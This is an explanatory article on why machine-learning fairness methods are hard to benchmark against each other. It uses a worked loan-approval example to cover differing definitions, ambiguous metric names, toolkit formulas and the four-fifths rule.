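# Why Machine-Learning Fairness Methods Are Hard to Compare: Configurable Definitions, Ambiguous Names and Mismatched Stages

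## Fairness methods, fairness definitions and how a benchmark compares them

Machine-learning systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, and their decisions often favour one group over another, such as men over women. A fairness method, which much of the literature calls "bias mitigation", changes the training data, the training process or the outputs of such a system to reduce these disparities. Researchers have published many of these methods, and software toolkits such as AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas offer ready-made versions. A benchmark runs several methods on the same data, scores the results and ranks the methods to help people choose among them. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue in *ABCFair* that the usual search for the best method on each dataset has limited practical value, because the methods address subtly but significantly different problems.

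### A lender and two groups

A lender, for example, might use a classifier to approve or refuse loans. For each applicant, the lender has features X, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and a sensitive attribute S, here sex, which defines the groups to compare. The label Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. A model fitted to past cases estimates each applicant's probability of repayment as a soft score R between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the score into a hard decision Ŷ. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan (Ŷ = 1) and one who scores 0.41 does not (Ŷ = 0).

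Leaving sex out of X would not ensure fairness, because other features often predict the sensitive attribute well enough to stand in for it (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*).

Suppose the lender tests the classifier on 200 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows:

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
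| 100 men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| 100 women | 28 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

The classifier is right about 152 of the 200, an accuracy of 76%. Three rates describe how it treats each group. The positive rate is the share of the group that the classifier approves: 60 of 100 men (0.60) and 40 of 100 women (0.40). The true positive rate is the share it approves among people who repaid: 48 of 60 men (0.80) and 28 of 40 women (0.70). The false positive rate is the share it approves among people who defaulted: 12 of 40 men (0.30) and 12 of 60 women (0.20).

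Each of the common fairness definitions asks for one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity asks for equal positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = man)

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so that women who would repay have the same chance of a loan as men who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = man)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for Y = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal as well. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity.

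A model rarely meets any of the definitions exactly, so benchmarks report a fairness violation, a number that measures how far off it is. The simplest measure is the gap between the two groups' rates. The lender's classifier has a violation of 0.20 for demographic parity and 0.10 for equal opportunity. Other formulas give different numbers for the same model. Defrance and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate and take the largest distance from 1, which gives 0.079 instead of 0.10 for equal opportunity.

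The definitions differ in more than arithmetic. Imagine a lender with perfect foresight, who approves exactly the people who will repay. In the table that means 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so the perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 0.20. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity. They also object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as the percentages match. (Their own definitions rely on the label Y, so they are only as good as the record of who "repaid".)

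### Where a method can intervene

Fairness methods fall into three families by their stage of intervention.

Pre-processing methods change the training data but not the learning algorithm. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used example that gives each record the weight P(S)·P(Y) / P(S, Y). If the lender's 200 records were training data, a woman who repaid would get a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and a woman who defaulted would get 0.83. The weights would be reversed for men. Pre-processing methods require access to the training data, and this one also requires a learning algorithm that accepts weights.

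In-processing methods change the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unfairness to the error that the algorithm minimises. They are the only family that can optimise accuracy and fairness together during training. However, Caton and Haas (2020) note in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that these methods require the ability to access and modify the training objective, which is not always possible.

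Post-processing methods adjust a finished model's outputs, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group. The lender could approve women from a score of 0.45 and men from 0.55. The lender does not need to retrain the model or see how it works internally, but must know each applicant's sex when deciding, which Defrance and colleagues say is often infeasible in practice.

### What a benchmark does

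Most fairness methods have a strength setting. In a penalty method, this is the weight on the penalty. A weight of zero gives the ordinary model, and increasing the weight usually reduces both the fairness violation and accuracy. A benchmark therefore trains each method many times. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) ran one method at eleven settings between 0.0001 and 500, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Some methods have no strength setting, so they contribute a single point to the comparison instead of a curve. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed documentation format for fairness methods, has a separate label for this property.

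Each trained model becomes a dot on a plot with the fairness violation on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, so that good models sit towards the upper left. Say the lender tries a penalty method at four strengths and gets these results:

| Strength | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.13 |
| 20 | 73% | 0.04 |

The model at strength 1 is both more accurate and fairer than the one at strength 5, so there is no reason to choose the model at strength 5. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on at least one. The three remaining models form the Pareto frontier, and the choice among them depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up for fairness.

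To rank methods, a benchmark has to reduce these frontiers to comparable numbers. One way is to set a maximum permitted violation and find which method reaches the highest accuracy within it. Defrance and colleagues do this because, they argue, real applications will have some such limit. Another way is to compare hypervolume, which on this plot is the area that a frontier covers, measured from a fixed corner where both accuracy and fairness are poor. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) pairs hypervolume with an inverted version that measures how bad a method's worst trade-offs are, because a method can produce a good frontier at some settings and poor models at others.

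All of this happens after someone has chosen which violation goes on the horizontal axis. Here are two methods, A and B, on the lender's 200 borrowers:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 42 of 60 who repaid, 8 of 40 who defaulted | 33 of 40 who repaid, 17 of 60 who defaulted | 75% | 0 | 0.125 |
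| Method B | 45 of 60 who repaid, 10 of 40 who defaulted | 30 of 40 who repaid, 15 of 60 who defaulted | 75% | 0.10 | 0 |

A benchmark that permits a violation of 0.05 admits only A if it scores demographic parity and only B if it scores equal opportunity, even though it uses the same eight counts. A meets demographic parity by approving exactly half of each group, while B meets equal opportunity by approving three quarters of the people who repaid in each group. B's approval rates are 55% for men and 45% for women because men in this sample repaid more often.

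### Three obstacles to a fair comparison

Here, a method's target definition is the fairness definition it is built or set to satisfy, and the scored definition is the one a benchmark measures. Defrance and colleagues describe three ways the relation between the two can make a ranking of methods misleading.

Many methods let the user choose the target definition, and others do not. Among the ten that Defrance and colleagues ran, two penalty methods from the package fairret can equalise any of seven statistics, including the positive rate and the true positive rate. Prejudice Remover, another penalty method, works only on positive rates, and Label Flipping, which alters labels in the training data, has no target definition. If a benchmark scores equal opportunity, the user can set the fairret methods to target it but cannot do so with the other two. Defrance and colleagues conclude that such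 methods are comparable only on the definitions they share, and they say that the configurable method will "likely" have an advantage. D'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, search for models with high accuracy and a small gap in positive rates, and they report significant improvements under definitions that the search did not use, so the advantage is not certain. Even when the target matches the score, how well a method performs can depend on the definition. Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for record weights, once with demographic parity as the objective and once with a measure based on false negatives, and scored each run on its own objective. Over eleven datasets, the advantage over simpler weights was most widespread for demographic parity.

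Names are a second source of trouble because two methods can share a label and compute different things. Defrance and colleagues give the example of "demographic parity", which some authors treat as one kind of "group fairness", some treat as a synonym for it, and some specify in a "strong" version. Caton and Haas also complain of inconsistent naming across the field. The differences can be large. Suppose a paper measures demographic parity by comparing average soft scores, while the lender compares approvals. Averages of 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men look nearly equal, but with a threshold of 0.5 they are compatible with a loan for every man and for no woman. A reader who sees "demographic parity" in the documentation of two methods may therefore wrongly assume that they share a target, with nothing to signal the mistake. Even *ABCFair* uses both "equalized opportunity" and "equal opportunity"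 for the same condition on true positive rates, though this is harmless because the formula appears next to the name.

The last obstacle is that a benchmark scores final decisions, but a method may act only on the data or on a representation, meaning the internal numbers into which a model converts each applicant's features before it computes a score. In the record weights example above, women who repaid count for 40 × 1.25 = 50 after weighting and women who defaulted also count for 50. The same holds for men, so the two groups have identical repayment rates in the weighted data, which is a form of demographic parity in the training labels. But the model still learns from incomes and debts that may differ between the groups, and a threshold is still applied to its scores, so the weights don't determine how many women score above the threshold. Defrance and colleagues write that parity in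 the data or the representation "may not perfectly align" with parity in the output. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that its own pre-processing method generally gave a less efficient trade-off than two in-processing rivals, and explains that the rivals optimise the decision boundary directly. But a single ranking of the three methods would leave out that a data distributor can apply pre-processing before releasing a dataset, and that in-processing can't be used on a legacy system whose training nobody can alter.

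### What a ranking is evidence for

The scores are still correct, and A in the example does have a gap of zero in positive rates. But it is doubtful whether this score shows that A is the better method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test. A score supports a conclusion beyond the benchmark only together with further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, applying a ranking to other settings requires evidence that scores on one metric are informative about scores on other relevant metrics.

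Sometimes that assumption holds. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set, models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking, which was also largely the same across several ways of counting a correct answer. Those metrics are all meant to measure performance on one task, naming what is in a picture. Demographic parity and equal opportunity, by contrast, impose different requirements on the lender, and there is no general reason to expect a method that achieves one to rank ahead of other methods on the other.

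So a leaderboard supports "A is better than B" only if both methods were set the same task, which the leaderboard does not show. Suppose B is configurable, and the benchmark scored demographic parity but ran B on its default, equal opportunity. A's higher score would then be evidence only about B's default setting. B might have matched or beaten A if set to demographic parity, and the only way to find out is to run it again with that setting.

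## Evidence from papers and software: one name, several formulas

Rerunning method B with its target set to "demographic parity" gives a valid comparison only if B's software and the benchmark compute the same quantity under that name. They may well compute different ones, because the literature has at least eight names for the condition of equal positive rates, and some of those names also refer to other conditions. Even papers that agree on the condition measure it with different formulas.

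### How the names multiplied

In 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer measured discrimination by the difference in positive rates between a favoured and a disfavoured group, a measure that later papers call the Calders-Verwer score. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used the term "statistical parity" in 2012, and "demographic parity" came into use alongside it. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) lists "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking" as other names for the same condition. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) adds "statistical fairness", "equal parity" and "independence".

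Ambiguous names cause more trouble than synonyms, and "group fairness" has two meanings. Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin's 2018 survey uses it for equal rates of positive predictions across groups, also called statistical parity or demographic parity. A survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues uses it for all definitions that compare groups, including equalized odds. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), who tried to put the field's terms into one notation in *Fairness Metrics*, list it as another name for statistical parity. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026), written partly to clear up conflicting names, uses both meanings. It introduces group fairness as the broad class and later gives "simply Group Fairness" as another name for demographic parity. Someone who reads that a method "enforces group fairness" therefore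 can't tell whether it equalises approvals, errors or something else.

In probability theory, two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. The term "independence" alone doesn't specify which of a model's outputs must be independent of sex. Grazioso and colleagues apply it to the predicted class, which gives ordinary demographic parity. Charpentier and colleagues define it for the score, which is a much stronger requirement. But they also list "independence" as a synonym of demographic parity, and the weaker of their two versions of demographic parity requires only equal average scores. They write the stronger version with the symbol Ŷ, which they had used shortly before for the predicted class, and only the explanation after the formula makes clear that they mean the score.

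"Statistical parity" has more than one formula. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) give it as another name for the gap between two groups' positive rates, but report that other authors use it for the gap between a group's rate and the whole population's rate. For the lender who approves 60% of men, 40% of women and 50% of everyone, the first formula gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.10.

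Other definitions have the same problem. Predictive parity usually means that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in every group, but Garg and colleagues note that some authors also require refused applicants to be equally likely to default. The formulas vary more when a model chooses among more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues found a version of "overall accuracy equality" that takes, for each possible prediction, the share of cases in which that prediction was right, and compares the sum of these shares across groups. A group's sum can exceed 1, so it isn't a measure of accuracy.

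### Decisions, average scores and whole distributions

A glossary would clear up much of this. Papers that apply parity to different outputs of the model are harder to reconcile, because a model can satisfy one version of parity and badly fail another. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) sets out three versions.

Ordinary demographic parity concerns hard decisions at one threshold. Mean-score parity requires equal average soft scores:

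E[R | S = a] = E[R | S = b]

Jiang and colleagues explain that researchers often use this as a stand-in for parity of decisions, which is difficult to optimise directly. Training improves a model through small changes, and a small change in a score usually doesn't change the decision. Their own proposal, strong demographic parity, requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group, so that positive rates are equal at every threshold.

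Suppose that half of group A has a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, while a quarter of group B has 0.8 and the rest 0.4. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so the model satisfies mean-score parity exactly. The approvals look quite different:

| Threshold | Group A approved | Group B approved | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
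| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model favours A at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 it favours B by twice as much. A lender that relaxed its credit policy would reverse the disparity without changing the model.

To measure how far a model is from strong demographic parity, Jiang and colleagues take the size of the gap at each threshold and average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ |P(R > t | A) − P(R > t | B)| dt

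In the example, the gap is 0.50 for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, 0.25 between 0.4 and 0.8, and zero elsewhere. The result is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20. This is the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, which show the share of each group at or below each threshold.

The same number is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average change in score needed to turn one distribution into another. Turning A's scores into B's means moving a quarter of the group from 0.8 to 0.4 and half of it from 0.2 to 0.4, which gives 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two quantities are always equal, and that both also equal the share of decisions the move would change, on average, if the threshold were chosen at random. In this example, that share is one in five of group A's decisions.

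Mean-score parity can hold even when this integral is above zero. A group's average score equals the area under its curve P(R > t), so the difference between two groups' averages is the same integral without the absolute value. Here the two parts of that integral are −0.10 and +0.10, which cancel.

A small Wasserstein distance is weaker evidence than it may seem, however. It is only 0.02 if every woman scores 0.49 and every man 0.51, the earlier case in which every man gets a loan and no woman does. Exact strong parity rules this out, but a benchmark always permits some violation, and a limit of 0.05 on the distance would admit this model. The formula also gives every threshold equal weight, including thresholds that no lender would use. (The scale varies too. The summary measure that Jiang and colleagues propose for several groups adds the distance over every ordered pair, so it counts A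 against B and B against A and gives 0.40 in the earlier example.)

For some uses, the average score is the right thing to compare. Charpentier and colleagues study motor insurance models that predict the chance that a customer makes a claim. In a simple policy, the premium is proportional to that prediction, with no threshold. The average prediction in their data is 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women, against 8.67% overall, so an insurer could equalise average premiums by raising women's by 5.8% and lowering men's by 3%. The researchers find this too simple because it ignores differences in the shape of the two distributions, but customers would at least experience equal average premiums, whereas loan applicants never experience their group's average score.

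How far the choice between decisions and scores changes the ranking of real methods is a separate matter, which benchmarks have measured.

### From a condition to a number

Two papers may report different violations of demographic parity for the same model even if both define it as equal positive rates of hard decisions. For example, suppose a lender has three groups of 500, 300 and 200 applicants, with positive rates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. The lender approves 250 + 120 + 40 = 410 of the 1,000 applicants, a rate of 0.41.

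| Formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between groups | 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Smallest rate divided by largest | 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Largest relative deviation from the overall rate | 1 − 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Average distance from the overall rate, weighted by group size | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Difference after merging the two smaller groups | 0.50 − 0.32 | 0.18 |

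With a permitted violation of 0.10, this model passes on the weighted average and fails on the other differences and deviations. The weighted average is low because the group that does worst is also the smallest. Grazioso and colleagues prefer the largest difference for that reason, citing the political philosopher John Rawls for the principle that a system should be judged by how it treats the worst-off. However, the largest difference depends entirely on two groups, and a small group's rate may be extreme by chance.

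Merging groups also hides part of the disparity. The two smaller groups have a combined rate of 160 / 500 = 0.32, which differs from the rate of each group on its own.

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when rates are very high or very low. Suppose one toolkit permits a difference of up to 0.1 between two groups' rates, and another requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. If the higher rate is p, the lower can fall to p − 0.1 under the difference rule and to 0.8p under the ratio rule. These limits are equal only at p = 0.5. A lender that approves 95% of men must approve at least 85% of women under the difference rule, but only 76% under the ratio rule. If it approves 10% of men, it must approve at least 8% of women under the ratio rule, but could approve none under the difference rule.

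Ratios also depend on whether they compare approvals or refusals. If two groups have approval rates of 95% and 90%, the ratio of those rates is about 0.95, which looks close to parity. Their refusal rates are 5% and 10%, so one group is refused twice as often. The difference between the groups is 0.05 for both approvals and refusals.

Researchers must also choose which groups to compare. Bian and You list eight group-fairness measures, and the standard definition of each covers a single sensitive attribute. A lender that checks two attributes separately can miss a disparity completely. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, with approval rates of 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. Men, women, younger applicants and older applicants all have a rate of 0.50, but the rates for older men and younger women are 0.20 lower than those for the other two combined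 groups. Grazioso and colleagues treat every combination as a separate group, which reveals such gaps. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute, and many groups then contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

Outcomes can be merged as well as groups. Grazioso and colleagues trained a model on census data to sort people into three classes: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The largest demographic parity gap between the sexes across all three classes was 0.323. When they merged two of the classes in the same predictions, the gap was 0.049, 0.323 or 0.274, depending on which class they kept separate, so an auditor who kept the first class separate would have reported near-parity.

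### What the toolkits compute

Most users never write these formulas themselves and take whatever their toolkit provides. Three widely used toolkits have made different choices:

| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Rate of the "unprivileged" group minus that of the "privileged" group, or divided by it | Mean of the two signed gaps, or mean of their absolute values |
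| Fairlearn | Highest group rate minus the lowest, or lowest divided by highest | By default, the larger of the two gaps |
| Aequitas | Each group's rate divided by that of a reference group | A separate ratio for each error rate |

In AIF360, the user has to declare which group is privileged, and a negative difference means that this group has the advantage. Fairlearn doesn't require this, but its difference is never negative, so it doesn't show which group is behind. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing toolkit, reports that AIF360 supports only two groups while Fairlearn supports more. An AIF360 user would have to merge two of the three groups above. Merging the two smaller groups gives a gap of 0.18, and merging the two larger ones gives 0.26. The benchmark *ABCFair* uses the largest relative deviation from the overall rate, which would be 0.51 here.

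Names are ambiguous even within AIF360. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, describes "statistical parity difference" both as a measure of the labels in a dataset and as a measure of a model's predictions. For method A in the lender example, the difference is −0.20 in the labels, because fewer women than men repaid, and 0 in the predictions.

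Equalized odds is harder to reduce to one number because it involves two gaps, in true and in false positive rates. Bellamy and colleagues define the "average odds difference" as the mean of the two gaps with their signs. Opposite gaps can therefore cancel. Compare two classifiers:

| | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values | Larger gap |
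|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Classifier D | +0.02 | +0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With a permitted violation of 0.10, both classifiers pass under the signed mean, only D passes under the mean of absolute values, and neither passes under the larger gap. C is a clear case of the kind of inequality that equalized odds is meant to detect, because it is better at telling good borrowers from bad ones among women than among men.

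This cancellation also occurs with real models. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) applied record weights of the kind described earlier to a dataset of 297 heart patients and compared younger with older people. Over repeated runs, the median gap was +0.13 in true positive rates and −0.13 in false positive rates. The signed mean of the two gaps had a median of −0.06, within the range of −0.1 to 0.1 that they counted as "fair", following AIF360. The mean of the absolute gaps had a median of 0.106, just outside that range.

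### The four-fifths rule

The ratio form of demographic parity is called "disparate impact", after a doctrine in US discrimination law that covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended this. Many toolkits attach a limit of 0.8 to the ratio. This limit comes from the four-fifths rule in federal employment guidance. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

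Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that the toolkits present this rule of thumb as the law. In court, a claimant must choose an appropriate comparison population, such as the applicants, the borough or the whole city, and show a disparity with a suitable statistical test. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

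The disparate impact formula also differs from the federal rule it came from. In a 2015 paper that many toolkits follow, Michael Feldman and colleagues divide the minority's positive rate by the majority's and report disparate impact if the result is 0.8 or less. The federal rule compares every group with the most successful one. If an employer hires 60% of minority applicants and 40% of majority applicants, the 2015 formula gives 1.5, which does not indicate disparate impact. The federal rule gives 0.67, which counts as evidence of disparate impact against the majority.

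Watkins and colleagues then checked the documentation of seven toolkits and commercial products. All but Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, which the rule doesn't support. The open-source toolkits in the sample had more than 600,000 total downloads by February 2022. Leaving the threshold out didn't fully solve the problem. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one in Fairlearn and, finding none, used the 80% from AIF360 instead.

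Even the range of ratios considered fair varies between accounts of the same toolkit. Majumder and colleagues give AIF360's range as 0.8 to 1.2. Watkins and colleagues quote an AIF360 tutorial whose formula works out to 0.8 to 1.25. An advantage of the second range is that swapping the two groups doesn't change the result. A model with a ratio of 1.22 would be fair only under the second range.

### How often the measures disagree

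Majumder and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They applied 26 measures of a model's predictions and four measures of datasets, all from AIF360, to seven common datasets, including census incomes, German credit records and student grades. On each dataset they trained an ordinary logistic regression and two fairness methods, using 25 different train-test splits. They counted a result as "fair" if the measure lay between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for ratios.

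The share of the 26 prediction measures that rated the ordinary model unfair ranged from 23% on the student data to 77% on the Titanic passenger list. The reported median, which pools these shares with those for the dataset measures, is 62%. On a typical dataset, then, two people who pick different measures have a good chance of reaching opposite conclusions.

But the figure overstates how much the serious candidates disagree. One of the 26 measures is the selection rate, the share of all people who receive the favourable outcome. It doesn't compare groups, but the study gives it an ideal value of zero, so any model that approves more than a tenth of applicants is rated "unfair", as happened on all seven datasets. Several measures based on entropy had typical values of only 0.001 to 0.003, so they were almost certain to fall between −0.1 and 0.1 and count as fair. On COMPAS, a dataset about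 reoffending, one of them was 0.002 while the gap in positive rates was 0.264.

Comparing differences with ratios is more informative, because each pair uses the same two rates. On the student data, four of the study's six such pairs gave conflicting verdicts, and each time the difference was fair and the ratio unfair. The published verdicts show no conflicts on the other datasets, but they don't always match the medians in the same paper. By those medians, four pairs also conflict on the German credit data. The difference in false negative rates there was 0.077 (fair) and the ratio was 3.4 (unfair), as expected when both rates are low. For positive rates, which were around 95%, the verdicts were reversed, with a difference of −0.164 (unfair) and a ratio of 0.836 (fair).

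The two fairness methods did not end the disagreement among the measures. On the census data, the record weights moved 13 of the 26 measures closer to their ideal values and 13 further away. On the German credit data, they moved 19 closer and 6 further away. A developer could use results from either dataset to argue that the method works, and a critic could use the census results to argue that it doesn't.

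### When synonyms are harmless

Majumder and colleagues conclude more reassuringly from the same experiment that many supposedly different measures are near-duplicates. They calculated how strongly each pair of measures correlated across the 25 splits and grouped the strongly correlated ones. The 26 prediction measures formed seven clusters, and the four dataset measures formed three. They argue that it is therefore enough to choose the kind of fairness one wants and test one measure from each relevant cluster.

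For someone monitoring an ordinary model this is sensible advice. It is riskier for comparing fairness methods. One cluster contains the gap in positive rates together with the gap in true positive rates, and a method built to close one of these may leave the other open, as methods A and B did for the lender. The correlation describes the models in the experiment and may not survive a method that targets one member of the cluster. (The clusters also depend on where the authors chose to cut the tree of similarities, which they acknowledge.)

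Some synonyms are safe by arithmetic. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so the gaps in the two always have the same size and opposite signs, and it makes no difference which one a benchmark scores as long as it ignores the sign. With two groups, the distance between one group's rate and the overall rate is also tied to the gap between the groups:

rate of A − overall rate = (B's share of the population) × (rate of A − rate of B)

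On a given dataset the shares are fixed, so both formulas rank all models in the same order and only the limit needs converting. With two groups of equal size, a permitted gap of 0.10 corresponds to a permitted distance of 0.05 from the overall rate. A benchmark that applied 0.10 to both would allow twice the gap under the second formula.

Other synonyms are interchangeable only when parity is exact. Dutch authorities and researchers use a test called demographic population representativity, which checks whether a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the positive rates are equal, and conclude that the test is the same as statistical parity. The two conditions are equivalent, but as a measure of violation the test behaves like the ratio of positive rates, because a group's share of the people selected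 depends on how many times higher one rate is than the other.

Suppose men and women apply for loans in equal numbers and the lender has two models. The first approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the second approves 20% of men and 12% of women. The second has the smaller gap in positive rates, 0.08 against 0.10. But women receive 45% of the first model's loans and only 37.5% of the second's, so the first is fairer by the representativity test. The two measures rank these models in opposite orders, even though any model that is perfectly fair by one is perfectly fair by the other.

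## Evidence from mathematics: methods built for one definition and scored on another

Even when a benchmark and a method use the same formulas, the method may have no setting for the definition that the benchmark scores. This matters because the definitions are linked arithmetically, and satisfying one can make it impossible to satisfy another.

### How a method can take its target as a setting

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, describe a family of penalties that work with almost any definition of the "equal rates" kind. The user picks a statistic, such as the positive rate. During training, the software computes it for each group and for everyone together, and measures how far each group is from the overall value:

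violation of a group = | group's statistic / overall statistic − 1 |

One kind of penalty combines the groups' violations into a single number, and another measures how far the model is from the closest model that satisfies the definition. Either way, training minimises the prediction error plus λR, where R is the penalty and λ is its strength. For the lender's original classifier, with positive rates of 0.60 and 0.40 and an overall rate of 0.50, both groups have a violation of 0.20. The user can switch the target to equal opportunity without changing anything else in the training code. The software then compares true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 with the overall 0.76, and the violations become 0.05 and 0.08.

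Because of the division, a model can't lower its violation just by reducing both groups' approval rates by the same proportion. If the lender halved both rates, from 60% and 40% to 30% and 20%, the difference between the groups would halve too, but the violation would stay at 0.20.

Each statistic is a fraction, and the choice of definition comes down to who counts in the top and the bottom of it:

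| Definition | Top | Bottom | Does the bottom depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approved | everyone | no |
| Equal opportunity | approved and repaid | repaid | no |
| False positive parity | approved and defaulted | defaulted | no |
| Accuracy equality | correct decisions | everyone | no |
| Predictive parity | approved and repaid | approved | yes |
| False omission parity | refused and repaid | refused | yes |
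| Treatment equality | refused and repaid | approved and defaulted | yes |

The last column shows why some definitions are harder to target. When the denominator depends only on the data, equality between groups is a linear condition on the model's decisions, which standard optimisation handles well. When the denominator also depends on those decisions, the condition is no longer linear. Buyl and colleagues make it linear by requiring every group to match a fixed value, the model's current overall statistic, which they update during training. They have no proof that this converges. It worked well in their experiments, but they found these definitions far harder to enforce than the linear ones.

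One remaining approximation is that the penalty uses soft scores in place of decisions. A user who selects the positive rate is therefore training for mean-score parity, which does not guarantee parity in approval rates.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also makes the fairness definition a setting, but does so by changing the weights of the training records and leaving the learning algorithm alone. The algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. A wrapper then checks which group's rate is too far from the overall rate. It adds a penalty for approving members of a group with too many approvals and makes a matching reduction for the others. The algorithm trains again on the new weights, and the cycle repeats until neither the algorithm nor the wrapper can improve its result much by changing. The final classifier is a random mixture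 of the classifiers from all the rounds, and its training error is close to the lowest possible within the permitted violation of the definition.

The fairness target determines whose losses the wrapper changes. Normally a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Suppose the wrapper adds 0.1 to the loss for approving a man. For demographic parity, it does this for all men and subtracts 0.1 for all women. Approving a man who would repay now has a loss of 0.1 and refusing him still has a loss of 1, so his training weight is the difference, 0.9. For equal opportunity, the wrapper adds 0.1 only for men who repaid. There were 60 of them and 40 women who repaid, so it subtracts 0.15 for each of those women to balance the addition.

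| Training record | Weight for demographic parity | Weight for equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Man who defaulted | 1.1 | 1 |
| Woman who repaid | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| Woman who defaulted | 0.9 | 1 |

This also helps explain the older record weights, P(S)·P(Y) / P(S, Y). For the lender, they are 0.83 for men who repaid and 1.25 for men who defaulted, which amounts to a penalty of 0.17 for approving a man who repaid and 0.25 for approving one who defaulted. A demographic parity target would need the same penalty for both. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that these weights were a method for demographic parity, but that their own approach can produce them only when searching for equalized odds. When they scored the weights on demographic parity across four datasets, accuracy was good for the disparity that remained, but that disparity was often substantial.

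The reductions approach has limits of its own. It can't target predictive parity or calibration, because both concern people whom the model itself has selected. (The two papers disagree about treatment equality. Agarwal and colleagues list it among the definitions they can express, while Buyl and colleagues put it with the harder ones.)

### How the field shrinks

Prejudice Remover's penalty fixes its target. The penalty measures how much the prediction reveals about a person's group and does not use the true label. A user who wants equal true positive rates can only adjust the penalty's strength and check how those rates change.

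The benchmark *ABCFair* lists the targets that each of its ten methods can take. Sorted by statistic, the list looks like this:

| Statistic | Methods that can target it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | two fairret penalties, Exponentiated Gradient, Error Parity, Prejudice Remover, Data Repairer, Learning Fair Representations | 7 |
| True positive rate | two fairret penalties, Exponentiated Gradient, Error Parity | 4 |
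| False positive rate | two fairret penalties, Exponentiated Gradient, Error Parity | 4 |
| Accuracy | two fairret penalties, Exponentiated Gradient, LAFTR | 4 |
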